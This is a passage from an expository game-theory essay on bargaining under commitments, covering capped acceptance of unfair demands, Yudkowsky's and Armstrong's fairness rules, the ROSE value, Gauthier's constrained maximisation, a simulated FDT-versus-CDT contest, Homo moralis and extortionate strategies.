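The proofs also assume that rivals will not punish a player for being willing to renegotiate, and that players can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. They assume that everyone commits independently, so they do not yet cover a rival who commits first and announces it. Players who all want an improvement may still insist on different ones, which leaves them with another bargaining problem.

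For surrogate goals, the order of commitments may matter too. An agent who knows that rivals will threaten her successor only with water pistols risks little by making large demands now, whereas the successor dislikes being squirted and so has a reason to keep its demands modest. DiGiovanni therefore thinks it may be important to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. A hasty commitment could also rule out surrogate goals. For example, if developers forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war that killed everyone who could approve the change.

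## Bargaining with rivals who disagree about what is fair

When a rival commits to demanding more than a fair share, an agent can accept some of the time, but rarely enough that the rival gets less than a fair share on average. This limits what the rival can gain while still letting the agent accept some unfair deals. However, the agent needs some idea of what a fair share is, and the rival may have a different one.

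### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Suppose the sum is $20 and the agent thinks $10 each is fair, but her rival demands $15 for himself. If she always accepts, he has no reason to ask for less. If she always refuses, she loses the $5 he offered. If she accepts with probability p, he expects $15p, which is less than $10 if

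p < 10/15

So she accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time. He expects just under $10, and she expects about $3.33.

The rule comes from an online novel by Yudkowsky. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) extends it to threats and commitments. In the novel, the probability of accepting falls slightly further below the threshold as the demand grows, so a rival gains a little less by demanding more, but one who is honestly mistaken about what is fair loses almost nothing.

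If the players get something even when they fail to agree, the threshold changes. Let F be the rival's fair payoff, d what he demands and n what he gets without a deal. His demand doesn't pay if

p < (F − n)/(d − n)

In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where the rival insists on 14 instead of 12 and both get 8 without a deal, the threshold is again 2/3. The agent averages about 8.67, compared with 8 if she always refuses. A reader's comment on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposes almost the same rule, but sets the probability exactly at the threshold. The rival then gets as much on average from an unfair demand as from a fair one, so he has no reason to prefer the fair one.

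Other acceptance rules also resist exploitation but waste more money through rejected offers. One of Samin's readers suggests accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer. A rival who offers a share f then expects f(1 − f) of the total, which is highest when he offers half. But an agent offered $5 out of $20 would accept only a quarter of the time, so she would expect $1.25 instead of the $3.33 she would expect under capping. With capping, she accepts as often as she can without letting the rival gain from an unfair demand.

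People behave roughly like this in experiments. According to *Ultimatum Game*, they almost always accept half of $10, but below that, the lower the offer, the more likely they are to reject it. They are far more likely to accept $2 if they know that the proposer couldn't have offered more.

The rule assumes that a rejection is final. Suppose the rival demands $18 of the $20 but will offer an equal split if the agent refuses. The agent accepts the first offer with probability 10/18 and otherwise takes the second, so the rival expects about $14.44 and the agent about $5.56. Samin recommends always rejecting the first offer from someone who might make another, and applying the rule only to the last offer. A reader objects that people sometimes have good reasons to return with a better offer, for example because their alternative to the deal turned out worse than expected. An agent who refuses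 to reopen negotiations misses those deals, but may not be able to tell a good reason from a tactic if she does reopen them.

### Giving way in Chicken

In the last section's game of Chicken, two drivers get 3 each if both swerve. If the agent swerves with probability p against a rival who has committed to going straight, he gets 5p on average. This is less than the fair 3 if p is below 0.6. The table treats the small margin below 0.6 as zero:

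| The agent's response | Agent gets | Committed rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Always swerve** | 1 | 5 |
| **Swerve 60% of the time** | 0.6 | 3 |
| **Never swerve** | 0 | 0 |

Capping against a rival who commits leaves the agent below her security level of 1. This never happens in the ultimatum game, where her security level is 0. Capping benefits her only if enough rivals foresee it and decide not to commit. Let r be the share of rivals who commit only when it benefits them, and suppose the rest always commit. An agent who always swerves gets 1 from every rival. An agent who caps gets 3 from the first group and 0.6 from the rest, so she does better than one who always swerves if r is above 1/6. An agent who never swerves does better only if r is above 1/3.

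Capping's advantage over never swerving grows as the crash gets worse. If a crash gives each driver −9, the agent can swerve up to 6/7 of the time, because the remaining risk is enough to deter the rival. Against a rival who commits anyway, she averages about −0.43. Capping beats always swerving if r is above 5/12, while never swerving requires r to be above 5/6. As long as the crash is equally bad for both drivers, the capping agent never averages less than −1, however bad the crash is, and never needs more than half of her rivals to be responsive in order to do better than always swerving.

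An agent can give in less often to threats that create nothing of value, because the fair gain from making one is zero. Suppose a criminal demands $10,000 to restore a company's files, and a refusal costs him $1,000. The company can pay at most one time in eleven without making the attack profitable. If a refusal costs him nothing, any chance of payment makes the attack profitable. Samin advises agents not to give in to threats when they know nothing about the other side's payoffs.

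One of Samin's readers replies that a driver should obviously swerve for a boulder rolling towards her, so rivals have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answers that the driver should swerve for natural boulders, but not for those created to influence her. This helps only if she can tell them apart. Another reader, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that the rival has as much reason to ignore the agent's policy as the agent has to ignore the rival's commitment, so the acceptance probability doesn't end the race to commit.

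### A ladder of deals that are worse for both

Yudkowsky's earlier proposal achieves a similar effect without randomising. The agent lists deals, starting with the one she considers fair. Each later deal is worse for both sides, but she loses more than the rival does. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The rival makes a similar list based on what he considers fair, and they settle on a deal that appears on both lists. If the lists share no deal, they fall back on the Nash equilibrium.

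Suppose they are dividing $20, and the agent thinks (10, 10) is fair while the rival thinks (8, 12) is. If each step costs the person making the list $2 and the other $1, the lists are:

- the agent's: (10, 10), (8, 9), (6, 8)
- the rival's: (8, 12), (7, 10), (6, 8)

They agree on (6, 8) and waste $6. Each side gets less than either of them considers fair, so neither gains from having an unusual idea of fairness. The same step sizes produce the compromise of 10 and 11 in the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

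A step down has to leave the rival worse off even after he uses his other opportunities. Yudkowsky gives the example of selling someone half as many paperclips at a lower price. This doesn't penalize the buyer if he can get the other half elsewhere on the same terms.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests a rule that wastes less. Each side names a fair deal, and each receives what the other's deal assigns to it. In the example, the agent gets the $8 that the rival thinks she deserves, and he gets the $10 that she thinks he deserves. Both do better than at (6, 8). The trouble appears if the agent exaggerates and names (12, 8) as her fair deal:

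| The deal the agent calls fair | Result with the ladders | Result with Armstrong's rule |
|---|---|---|
| **(10, 10)** | 6, 8 | 8, 10 |
| **(12, 8)** | 4, 4 | 8, 8 |

Exaggerating costs her $2 with the ladders but nothing with Armstrong's rule, although it costs the rival $2. Armstrong's rule therefore leaves her indifferent to whether she exaggerates, and she can threaten to do it for free. One commenter imagines "pirates", agents who choose whatever hurts the other side most when their own payoff is the same. Armstrong's rule gives pirates no reason to avoid exaggerating, but even a small penalty gives them one. If each step cost the person making the list $1 and the other only 10 cents, the result would be about $7.78 and $9.78, close to Armstrong's $8 and $10.

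Yudkowsky adds that a few pushovers could destabilise Armstrong's rule. Suppose every agent considers (10, 10) fair except the pushovers, who accept whatever the other side calls fair. An agent who claims $12 gets $12 from a pushover and still gets $10 from anyone else, so even one pushover gives everyone a reason to claim $12. But two agents who both claim $12 get only $8 each. With the ladders, claiming $12 earns $12 from a pushover but only $8 from an agent who considers (10, 10) fair, so it pays only if more than half of the population are pushovers.

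### The cost of favouring yourself

All of these rules waste something when both sides favour themselves. *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* discusses two people who each insist on $60 out of $100. If both refuse anything less, they get nothing. If the responder accepts a $40 offer with a probability just under 40/60, the proposer expects about $40 and the responder about $26.67. Capping saves two thirds of the money on average, but two people who thought $50 each was fair would have kept all of it.

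Scott Garrabrant's 2017 essay *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea to any number of players. Each player has a "fair set", which contains the outcomes in which she doesn't consider herself exploited. It can include outcomes in which she exploits others. The players choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in everybody's fair set.

With arbitrary fair sets there might be no such outcome. Garrabrant therefore requires that each player have some response she considers fair to herself, whatever the others do. She may refuse to cooperate more often than her rival does, but she may not insist that he cooperate, because then she would have no fair response when he defects. Any random mixture of two fair responses must also be fair, and what counts as fair must not change abruptly when the others' behaviour changes slightly.

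Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to prove that equilibria exist, then guarantees an outcome that is in all the fair sets and in which every player's behaviour is an acceptable response to everyone else's. If players accept only their best replies, the outcomes in all the fair sets are exactly the Nash equilibria, but more generous players can do better.

In one of Garrabrant's examples, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each think that they should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Let a player's utility be twice the other's cooperation rate minus her own, so that full cooperation gives each player 1 and full defection gives each 0. Each player then thinks she deserves 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and the other deserves 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. For every unit by which she falls short of 1.1, she also requires the other to fall another 0.1 below 0.8:

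other's utility ≤ 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − own utility)

Both players impose this condition, so at the best outcome they can agree on, each gets a utility u for which

u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u)

This gives 0.9u = 0.69, or u ≈ 0.77. They each cooperate about 77% of the time and lose almost a quarter of what full cooperation would have given them.

More generally, suppose each player wants to cooperate with probability 1 − δ while the other always cooperates, and imposes a penalty of s where Garrabrant's players impose 0.1. Then each gets

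u = 1 − δ(2 + s)/(1 − s)

With δ = 0.1, each gets 0.8 if there is no penalty and 0.5 if the penalty is 0.5. With δ = 0, each gets 1 whatever the penalty is. So when everyone uses the rule, it does as well as possible if they are impartial, but a penalty meant to discourage exaggeration leaves them worse off if they all favour themselves.

The penalty may also be too weak to discourage a player who cares about coming out ahead. If only one of Garrabrant's players favours herself and the other thinks full cooperation is fair, she gets about 0.98 and the other gets 0.79. Compared with full cooperation, where each would get 1, she loses 0.02 and the other loses 0.21. She comes out ahead, but this isn't exploitation under the fairness rule because both get less than 1.

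### When each side wants everything

In Chicken, the most self-favouring drivers would each say that it is fair for the other to swerve while they go straight. Under Armstrong's rule, each gets a payoff of 1, which is what the other allows. If each driver requires that, for every unit she gives up, the other loses 0.1, they get about 0.56 each. If that penalty is 0.5, no deal better than a crash satisfies both.

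Under Armstrong's rule each player gets 1, which is also the fallback payoff in the proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues from the last section. Their programs output sets of acceptable outcomes instead of single points. A player can list her favourite outcome along with every outcome that is worse for both sides, so she can still get her favourite if her rival accepts it.

If she adds the fallback to her list for every rival, she may do worse against one who would have agreed to a better deal, because the procedure for choosing among shared outcomes might pick the fallback instead. The programs therefore read the rival's program before deciding what to list. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players cannot in general guarantee themselves more than the fallback, because two players who each expect the other to give in may refuse to offer anything better.

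The proof assumes that a rival won't respond to the added fallback by removing deals the player would have preferred. A fallback can make rivals more aggressive, so DiGiovanni suggests offering it only to rivals who don't react this way, but has not yet confirmed that this solves the problem.

### Who decides what is fair

When two people have an equal claim to a sum of money, an equal split is an obvious standard. In other cases, the players' utilities have no common unit, so they need a definition of fairness that doesn't depend on each player's scale. Several definitions meet this condition, and they give different results. Suppose two people divide $20 and get nothing if they fail to agree, but the second may keep at most $10.

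| Definition of a fair division | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash bargaining solution**: make the product of the two gains as large as possible | $10 | $10 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky solution**: give each the same fraction of the most they could get | $13.33 | $6.67 |
| **ROSE value** | $15 | $5 |

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay considers the Nash solution the only reasonable choice, while *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* favours Kalai-Smorodinsky. If one player believes in the ROSE value and the other in the Nash solution, and both use Armstrong's rule, the first gets $10 and the second gets $5. A quarter of the money is lost, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

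The ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value is a 2022 proposal for a fair point that rivals can't shift by making threats. In the example, the first person's favourite division is (20, 0) and the second's is (10, 10). Each starts with what the other's favourite would leave them, so the first starts with $10 and the second with nothing, and they split the remaining $10 equally.

Threats can change the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Suppose both people can keep any amount, so that all three definitions recommend $10 each. The first person then acquires a way to do $8 worth of damage to the second if they fail to agree. The Nash solution moves to $14 and $6, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about $11.67 and $8.33, while the ROSE value stays at $10 each. An agent who uses either of the first two as her fair point can therefore reward rivals for acquiring ways to harm her, even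 if she caps every unfair demand.

For a game in which two players can pay each other, let M be the largest total payoff they can achieve. Let S₁ be the most that player 1 could extract by moving first and paying player 2 to help:

S₁ = max over player 1's moves of (best total after the move − the most player 2 could get for himself after it)

Player 1's ROSE value is then ½M + ½(S₁ − S₂), where S₂ is the same quantity for player 2. In Chicken, each driver's ROSE value is 3. If player 1 adds to her move a device that destroys a fixed amount of player 2's utility whatever he does, S₁ and S₂ both fall by that amount, so she gains nothing.

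A device that hurts him only if he refuses to give in is different, because it can lower the second term without lowering the first. Such threats can still benefit the threatener, as the ROSE value's inventor concedes, but the gain no longer grows in proportion to the harm threatened. Games without payments may also have several ROSE points, in which case the players could disagree about which one to use.

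Agents might instead learn a common standard from experience. In Yudkowsky's novel, children who play the ultimatum game reject fewer and fewer offers as their ideas of fairness converge. But an agent who changes her idea of fairness whenever rivals reject it may become exploitable again. Samin would probably not make such changes when dealing with aliens, and certainly not in favour of an asymmetric split. One reader worries that without such learning, bargains more complicated than dividing a sum of money could waste almost as much under the rule as they would if agents never gave in.

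A standard of fairness also makes no difference unless the agent can refuse an offer. A critic of *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* points out that the examples tend to give both sides some power. If one person alone can decide how to divide $100, the other has nothing to accept or reject.

### Rivals who misstate their preferences

All the rules for capping a rival's payoff depend on knowing what that payoff is. In the division where the second person may keep only $10, he could pretend to have no limit. All three definitions would then give each person $10, so he would gain $5 if the first person used the ROSE value, $3.33 if she used the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and nothing if she used the Nash solution. But if he really had no limit and falsely claimed that someone else had offered him $8, all three definitions would give him $14 instead of $10.

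A rival can also gain by pretending to be more vulnerable than he is. In the version of Chicken where a crash gives each driver a payoff of −9, the agent swerves up to 6/7 of the time. If the rival's real payoff from a crash is only −1 and she swerves at that rate, he averages about 4.14 by going straight, which is more than the fair 3. To keep him below 3, she would have to swerve less than two thirds of the time. Bullies normally want others to think they don't mind a crash, but this one exaggerates his fear so that she thinks a small risk is enough to deter him.

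The agent may also misjudge what the rival has demanded. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) studies a game in which one player claims resources and the other sees the claim imperfectly before accepting or contesting it. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both players know each other's preferences exactly, and it is more likely when the observations are noisier. If the game is repeated, the players can deter aggressive claims and avoid conflict when the claimant also sees the other player's observation, but deterrence may be impossible when that observation is private.

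## Mixed populations: which theories gain ground

An agent can also misjudge her rival's type. With perfect recognition, conditional cooperators earned more than defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever their share of the population. But people have to judge by face or reputation, and a program may see only part of another's code. Conditional cooperators will then sometimes cooperate with a defector and sometimes defect against each other. If the types that earn more become more common, conditional cooperators gain ground only when they lose less from these mistakes than they gain from cooperating with each other.

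### How reliable recognition has to be

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) worked out how good their judgement has to be. He was answering the "Foole" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who grants that making an agreement can be rational but doubts that keeping it is. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever serves her best, so she defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair joint plan if she expects to do better that way than if nobody cooperated. With the standard payoffs, she cooperates when she is more than two thirds confident that the other player will, because she then expects more than the 2 that mutual defection gives her.

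Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", which means that others can judge their disposition better than chance but not with certainty. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, and let the rest be defectors. Let p be the probability that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a conditional cooperator mistakes a defector for one of her own kind. In all other cases both players defect and get 2. The average payoffs are then

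- for a conditional cooperator, 2 + rp − 2(1 − r)q
- for a defector, 2 + 3rq

The conditional cooperator gains 1 whenever she succeeds in cooperating and loses 2 whenever a defector dupes her, while the defector gains 3 by duping someone. Conditional cooperators earn more if rp is greater than 3rq + 2(1 − r)q, or equivalently if

p/q > 1 + 2/r

| Share of conditional cooperators | p/q must exceed | If p is 0.9, q must be below |
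|---|---|---|
| **Nearly everyone** | 3 | 30% |
| **One half** | 5 | 18% |
| **One quarter** | 9 | 10% |
| **One tenth** | 21 | 4.3% |
| **One hundredth** | 201 | 0.45% |

The threshold rises as r falls because rare cooperators seldom meet each other but often meet defectors who might exploit them. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, conditional cooperators spread when they start as more than a quarter of the population and decline when they start as less. The same skill at recognition can therefore lead to a population of cooperators or to one of defectors.

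In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) adds accidental exploitation to the model. If only one of two conditional cooperators recognises the other, the one who does gets 0 and the other gets 5. With the standard payoffs, such accidents make no difference on average, because 0 and 5 have the same average as 3 and 2. The formula still holds if p is each conditional cooperator's probability of recognising the other.

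### What the condition takes for granted

Franssen also argues that Gauthier's reasoning fits only a single rational actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. Gauthier has each person choose a disposition while treating everyone else's as fixed. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if some other people's dispositions depend on that person's. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, finds it inconsistent to assume that others respond to that person when choosing acts but not when choosing dispositions.

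This objection matters less if nobody chooses a disposition and successful dispositions spread. The share r is then a fact about the population at a given time, and the formula shows which type is getting higher payoffs. But the condition no longer shows that keeping agreements is rational, which is what Gauthier wanted to show.

Mintoff raises another difficulty, which arises even when dispositions are fully visible. If two people will each cooperate only if they expect the other to, each may wait for the other indefinitely. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested that constrained maximisers look for some other trait in each other, such as a readiness to repay cooperation when moving second. (Two FairBots get past the same obstacle using Löb's theorem.) The problem doesn't show up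 in Gauthier's p, which covers only the cases in which recognition leads to cooperation.

The comparison also covers only two dispositions. As Mintoff points out, Gauthier's argument shows at most that constrained maximisation is better than straightforward maximisation, and a third disposition may be better than both. The obvious candidate is defecting while looking like a conditional cooperator. Suppose half the population are conditional cooperators and half are ordinary defectors, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. The conditional cooperators average 2.35 and the ordinary defectors average 2.15. A lone defector who looks exactly like a conditional cooperator dupes 90% of the conditional cooperators she meets, so she averages 3.35.

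If other defectors copy her, q rises towards p. Once they are equal, p/q is 1, but conditional cooperators need it to be at least 3, however common they are. Gauthier's argument therefore depends on how hard it is to fake a disposition. Defectors have as much reason to get better at faking as cooperators have to get better at detecting it.

### A simulated contest between FDT and CDT

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) applied the same idea to decision theories. In a computer simulation, FDT agents played single Prisoner's Dilemmas against CDT agents, who always defect, and against unconditional cooperators. Each agent scored 7 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 10 and a lone cooperator 1.

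The population had 10,000 agents, with equal numbers of each type at the start. Before a game, each player received a signal about the other's type that was right 90% of the time. Every generation, the agents played 100 games against random opponents. Then 1% of them reproduced and 1% died, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% changed to a type picked at random.

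An FDT agent who receives the signal "FDT" reasons that her opponent probably runs the same procedure and has probably received the same signal about her. Whatever her procedure returns for that signal, his probably returns too, so she cooperates. If the signal says anything else, she defects. The average payoffs in the first round were:

| | Against CDT | Against a cooperator | Against FDT | Overall |
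|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDT** | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| **CDT** | 4 | 10 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1 | 7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Because of mistaken signals, FDT agents earned 0.15 less than CDT agents against each of the other types, but they earned 2.4 more against other FDT agents. They then took over the population.

Topper then varied the accuracy of the signal. At 60% or below, FDT agents never found cooperation worthwhile, so they defected against everyone and spread no faster than CDT agents. At about 65%, they began to win. A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. With these payoffs, cooperating always costs a player 3 and gives the other 6. Suppose the unconditional cooperators have died out, the other two types are equally common, and the signal has accuracy s, with its errors divided equally between the two wrong types. An opponent who appears to be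 FDT really is with probability 2s/(1 + s), and he sees her correctly with probability s. So cooperating pays if

6 × s × 2s/(1 + s) > 3

which is true when s is above about 0.64.

These payoffs favor cooperators more than the standard ones do. When half the population are conditional cooperators, Gauthier's condition requires p/q to be above 3 with Topper's payoffs and above 5 with the standard ones. Topper also tried six random sets of Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and found that FDT still did very well.

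FDT agents defect against unconditional cooperators, which helps protect the FDT population. In a population almost entirely of FDT agents, an unconditional cooperator averages 1.3 points and an FDT agent 6.7, so unconditional cooperators cannot spread. If the FDT agents cooperated with them, unconditional cooperators would earn as much as everyone else and might become common by chance. Defectors could then exploit them and spread. So even an agent that does not need the extra points has a reason to exploit unconditional cooperators.

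### Whether CDT agents can resist, or return

In another run, Topper started with a large majority of CDT agents. FDT agents still took over, though more slowly. But when Topper turned off mutation, the ratio stayed at about nine CDT agents to one FDT agent. Topper concludes that FDT agents can invade a CDT population, but not vice versa.

Mutation seems to have done much of the work. Topper reports that FDT agents began to cooperate with each other only when the two groups were about equal in size. Until then they behaved just like CDT agents, so they could not have earned more. But if 0.1% of agents change to a random type in each generation, more CDT agents become FDT agents than the reverse, simply because there are more CDT agents to begin with. This pushes the two groups towards equal size even if neither does better. (It is odd that cooperation began so late. With a 90% accurate signal,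 the calculation above implies that it should pay once FDT agents make up about 6.5% of the population.)

Whether FDT agents resist invasion also depends on the payoffs and the signal. Topper argues that FDT can never do worse than CDT here, because an FDT agent cooperates only when she expects to gain by it. But CDT agents may gain even more than she does, because she sometimes mistakes them for FDT agents and cooperates with them. Take the standard payoffs, with half the population using FDT, p at 0.9 and q at 0.3. An FDT agent who receives the signal "FDT" is 75% sure that it is right. Cooperating loses her 2 and gains her an average of 3 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 2.025, so she cooperates. FDT agents then average 2.15, which is more than the 2 they would get by always defecting but less than the 2.45 that CDT agents average.

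At this accuracy, CDT agents could slowly spread from a small minority to about half the population, at which point FDT agents would stop cooperating. An FDT agent tries to maximise her own payoff, but her type spreads only if she earns more than the others.

Topper also tested the theories in a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and earns more the closer it is to two thirds of the average. At the start, a third of the players guessed at random, and the CDT and FDT agents calculated their guesses from the mix of types. FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly two thirds of the average, and CDT agents guessed 23.68. But CDT survived, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Once the random guessers had died out, both theories recommended guessing 0, so FDT had an advantage only when mutation produced new random guessers.

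The CDT agents were disadvantaged in this game because Topper had them ignore other CDT agents when estimating the average. Topper acknowledges that this made them rather shallow, and that the FDT agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma also behave oddly. Even when every agent uses FDT and knows it, they defect whenever the signal wrongly indicates otherwise. They therefore average 6.7 when they could average 7.

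### The secret handshake

The simulation's most important limit is that no agent fakes the FDT signal. CDT agents send the signal "CDT" 90% of the time, whatever they would gain by sending another. In a population of FDT agents, a defector who sent the FDT signal as reliably as the others would average 9.4, while the FDT agents would average 6.7. Topper defends the assumption that people are partly transparent by citing the hypothesis that human intelligence evolved through competition to detect and conceal lies. But that competition would change the signals' accuracy, which the simulation keeps fixed.

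The economist Arthur Robson described in 1990 how such signals might appear and disappear. In a population of defectors, some mutants begin to use a new signal, a "secret handshake". They cooperate with anyone who gives it and defect against everyone else. Defectors don't know the signal, so they can't take advantage of the mutants, who earn more and spread.

Then a new kind of mutant gives the handshake and defects. Let h be the share of honest handshakers and f the share of fakers. With the standard payoffs,

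- honest handshakers average 2 + h − 2f
- fakers average 2 + 3h
- ordinary defectors average 2

The fakers always do best. Once there are more than half as many fakers as honest handshakers, the honest ones earn less than ordinary defectors and begin to die out faster than the defectors. The population returns to defection until someone invents another handshake. An FDT population that relied on a signal like Topper's could break down in the same way unless its members could check that a player who gave the signal would cooperate.

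### Homo moralis

Cooperators can also gain ground without recognising anyone, if they meet each other more often than by chance. This can happen because children tend to resemble their relatives and people often copy their neighbours. Economists measure this tendency by the degree of assortative matching, σ. In a simple version, a player meets someone of her own type with probability σ and otherwise meets a random member of the population.

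Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked in 2013 which preferences would survive under such matching if players could not observe each other's preferences. Their answer was a type they called Homo moralis. As Salonia (2024), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, explains, Homo moralis values a mixture of the payoff she actually gets and the payoff she would get if the other player did what she does. If π(x, y) is the payoff from doing x when the other player does y, her utility is

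U(x, y) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x)

where κ is the weight she gives to the imagined case. If κ is 0, she cares only about her actual payoff, and if κ is 1, she cares only about what would happen if both did the same.

Alger and Weibull proved that the stable weight is κ = σ. To see why, suppose almost everyone does x, and a few mutants do y. A mutant meets another mutant with probability σ and otherwise meets someone who does x, so her average payoff is

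(1 − σ) π(y, x) + σ π(y, y)

This is the utility that a Homo moralis with κ = σ gives to doing y when the other player does x. If the members of the population already maximise this utility, no mutant can earn more than they do. Salonia reports that Homo moralis is the only type with continuous preferences that is stable in every kind of game the model covers.

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, Homo moralis cooperates if κ is above 2/3, whatever she expects the other player to do. Cooperating subtracts 2 from the part of her utility with weight 1 − κ and adds 1 to the part with weight κ. Full siblings who inherit their type have a σ of about a half, so they would defect. An EDT agent who faces an imperfect copy has an equivalent threshold, and cooperates if the copy matches her more than five times in six. The thresholds are equivalent because if a player meets her own type two thirds of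 the time, and otherwise meets someone equally likely to cooperate or defect, the other player's act matches hers exactly five times in six.

But Homo moralis takes the other player's act as given and does not treat her own choice as evidence about it. She can therefore follow CDT, while preferring to do what would be good if both did it. Salonia distinguishes this reasoning from magical thinking, in which people expect others to be more likely to do something if they do it themselves. In this model, selection produces cooperation by changing what agents want, without needing to change how they make decisions.

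Homo moralis is also easy to exploit. With a κ of 0.7, she cooperates even when she knows her opponent will defect, and gets the sucker's payoff. Her type can still gain ground. If σ is also 0.7 and half the population cooperates, cooperators average 2.55 and defectors 2.45, because defectors mostly meet each other. If players met entirely at random, σ would be 0 and the stable type would be selfish.

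What counts as "the same" act can depend on how the acts are named. In an example from Salonia, two players each pick left, middle or right. Both get 1 if they both pick left, or if one picks middle and the other right. Otherwise both get 0. Suppose a player with a κ of 1 thinks the other is equally likely to pick middle or right. Left is then certain to earn her nothing, while middle and right each have an even chance of earning 1. She still picks left, because it is the only move that would earn 1 if both players made it. Swapping the names of one player's middle and right moves would make her indifferent between all three.

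Salonia proposes to avoid this by having a player imagine that the other player makes an equal sacrifice, whatever his moves are called. In symmetric games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposal gives the same results as Homo moralis.

### Beating every opponent and losing ground

Hard bargainers do well only when they are rare. Koons (1994) considers a society in which nearly everyone is "broadly compliant", Gauthier's term for people who will cooperate even on terms unfair to them. Some people can then gain by insisting on more than their fair share. But these "unjust" people cannot cooperate with each other, so if there are too many of them, some do better by becoming compliant. The two types end up in a stable mixture.

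Suppose pairs of people divide $20. Compliant people split it equally with each other, but accept $8 from an unjust person, who insists on $12. Two unjust people get nothing because they can't agree. Both types average $9.60 when a fifth of the population is unjust. Someone who always refuses unfair offers would average only $8 in this population. Someone who accepts them just under five sixths of the time, so that insisting on $12 earns an unjust person slightly less than an equal split would, would average about $9.33. Neither policy can spread when few people use it, because each person who rejects an unfair offer loses money by doing so, while everyone benefits if there are fewer unjust people.

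If nearly everyone refused unfair offers, unjust people would earn almost nothing and die out. Compliant people would then do as well as those who refuse, and could become more common by chance. Unjust people could return if compliant people came to make up more than five sixths of the population.

Some strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma have the same weakness. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. For example, she can choose her moves so that

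her average − 2 = 6 × (his average − 2)

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can use a strategy that makes her gain over mutual defection six times her opponent's. Press and Dyson called such strategies extortionate. Her opponent's best reply is to cooperate in every round, which gives him an average of 2.25 per round and her 3.5. Over four rounds that comes to 9 and 14, the same skewed bargain that Yudkowsky thought an agent should refuse. An extortioner never falls behind her opponent in the long run, so she passes one of the tests of unexploitability.

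But when two extortioners play each other, both of their equations can hold only if each averages 2. Suppose a share e of the population are extortioners, and the rest cooperate with each other and always give their best reply to an extortioner. Extortioners then average 3.5 − 1.5e and the others 3 − 0.75e, so extortioners spread until they make up two thirds of the population. At that point everyone averages 2.5, less than the 3 they would all get without extortioners.

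Extortion fails against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' long-run averages equal, and the extortioner's equation then holds only if both are 2. Tit-for-tat players average 3 with each other, so in a population where a fraction e are extortioners and the rest play tit-for-tat, the extortioners average 2 and the others 3 − e. The extortioners die out even though they never average less than an opponent in the long run. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found in 2013 that extortionate strategies are generally unstable in evolving populations because they do so badly against themselves. They also found that an extortioner could avoid this by recognising other extortioners and cooperating with them, but she would then depend on a signal that others might learn to fake.
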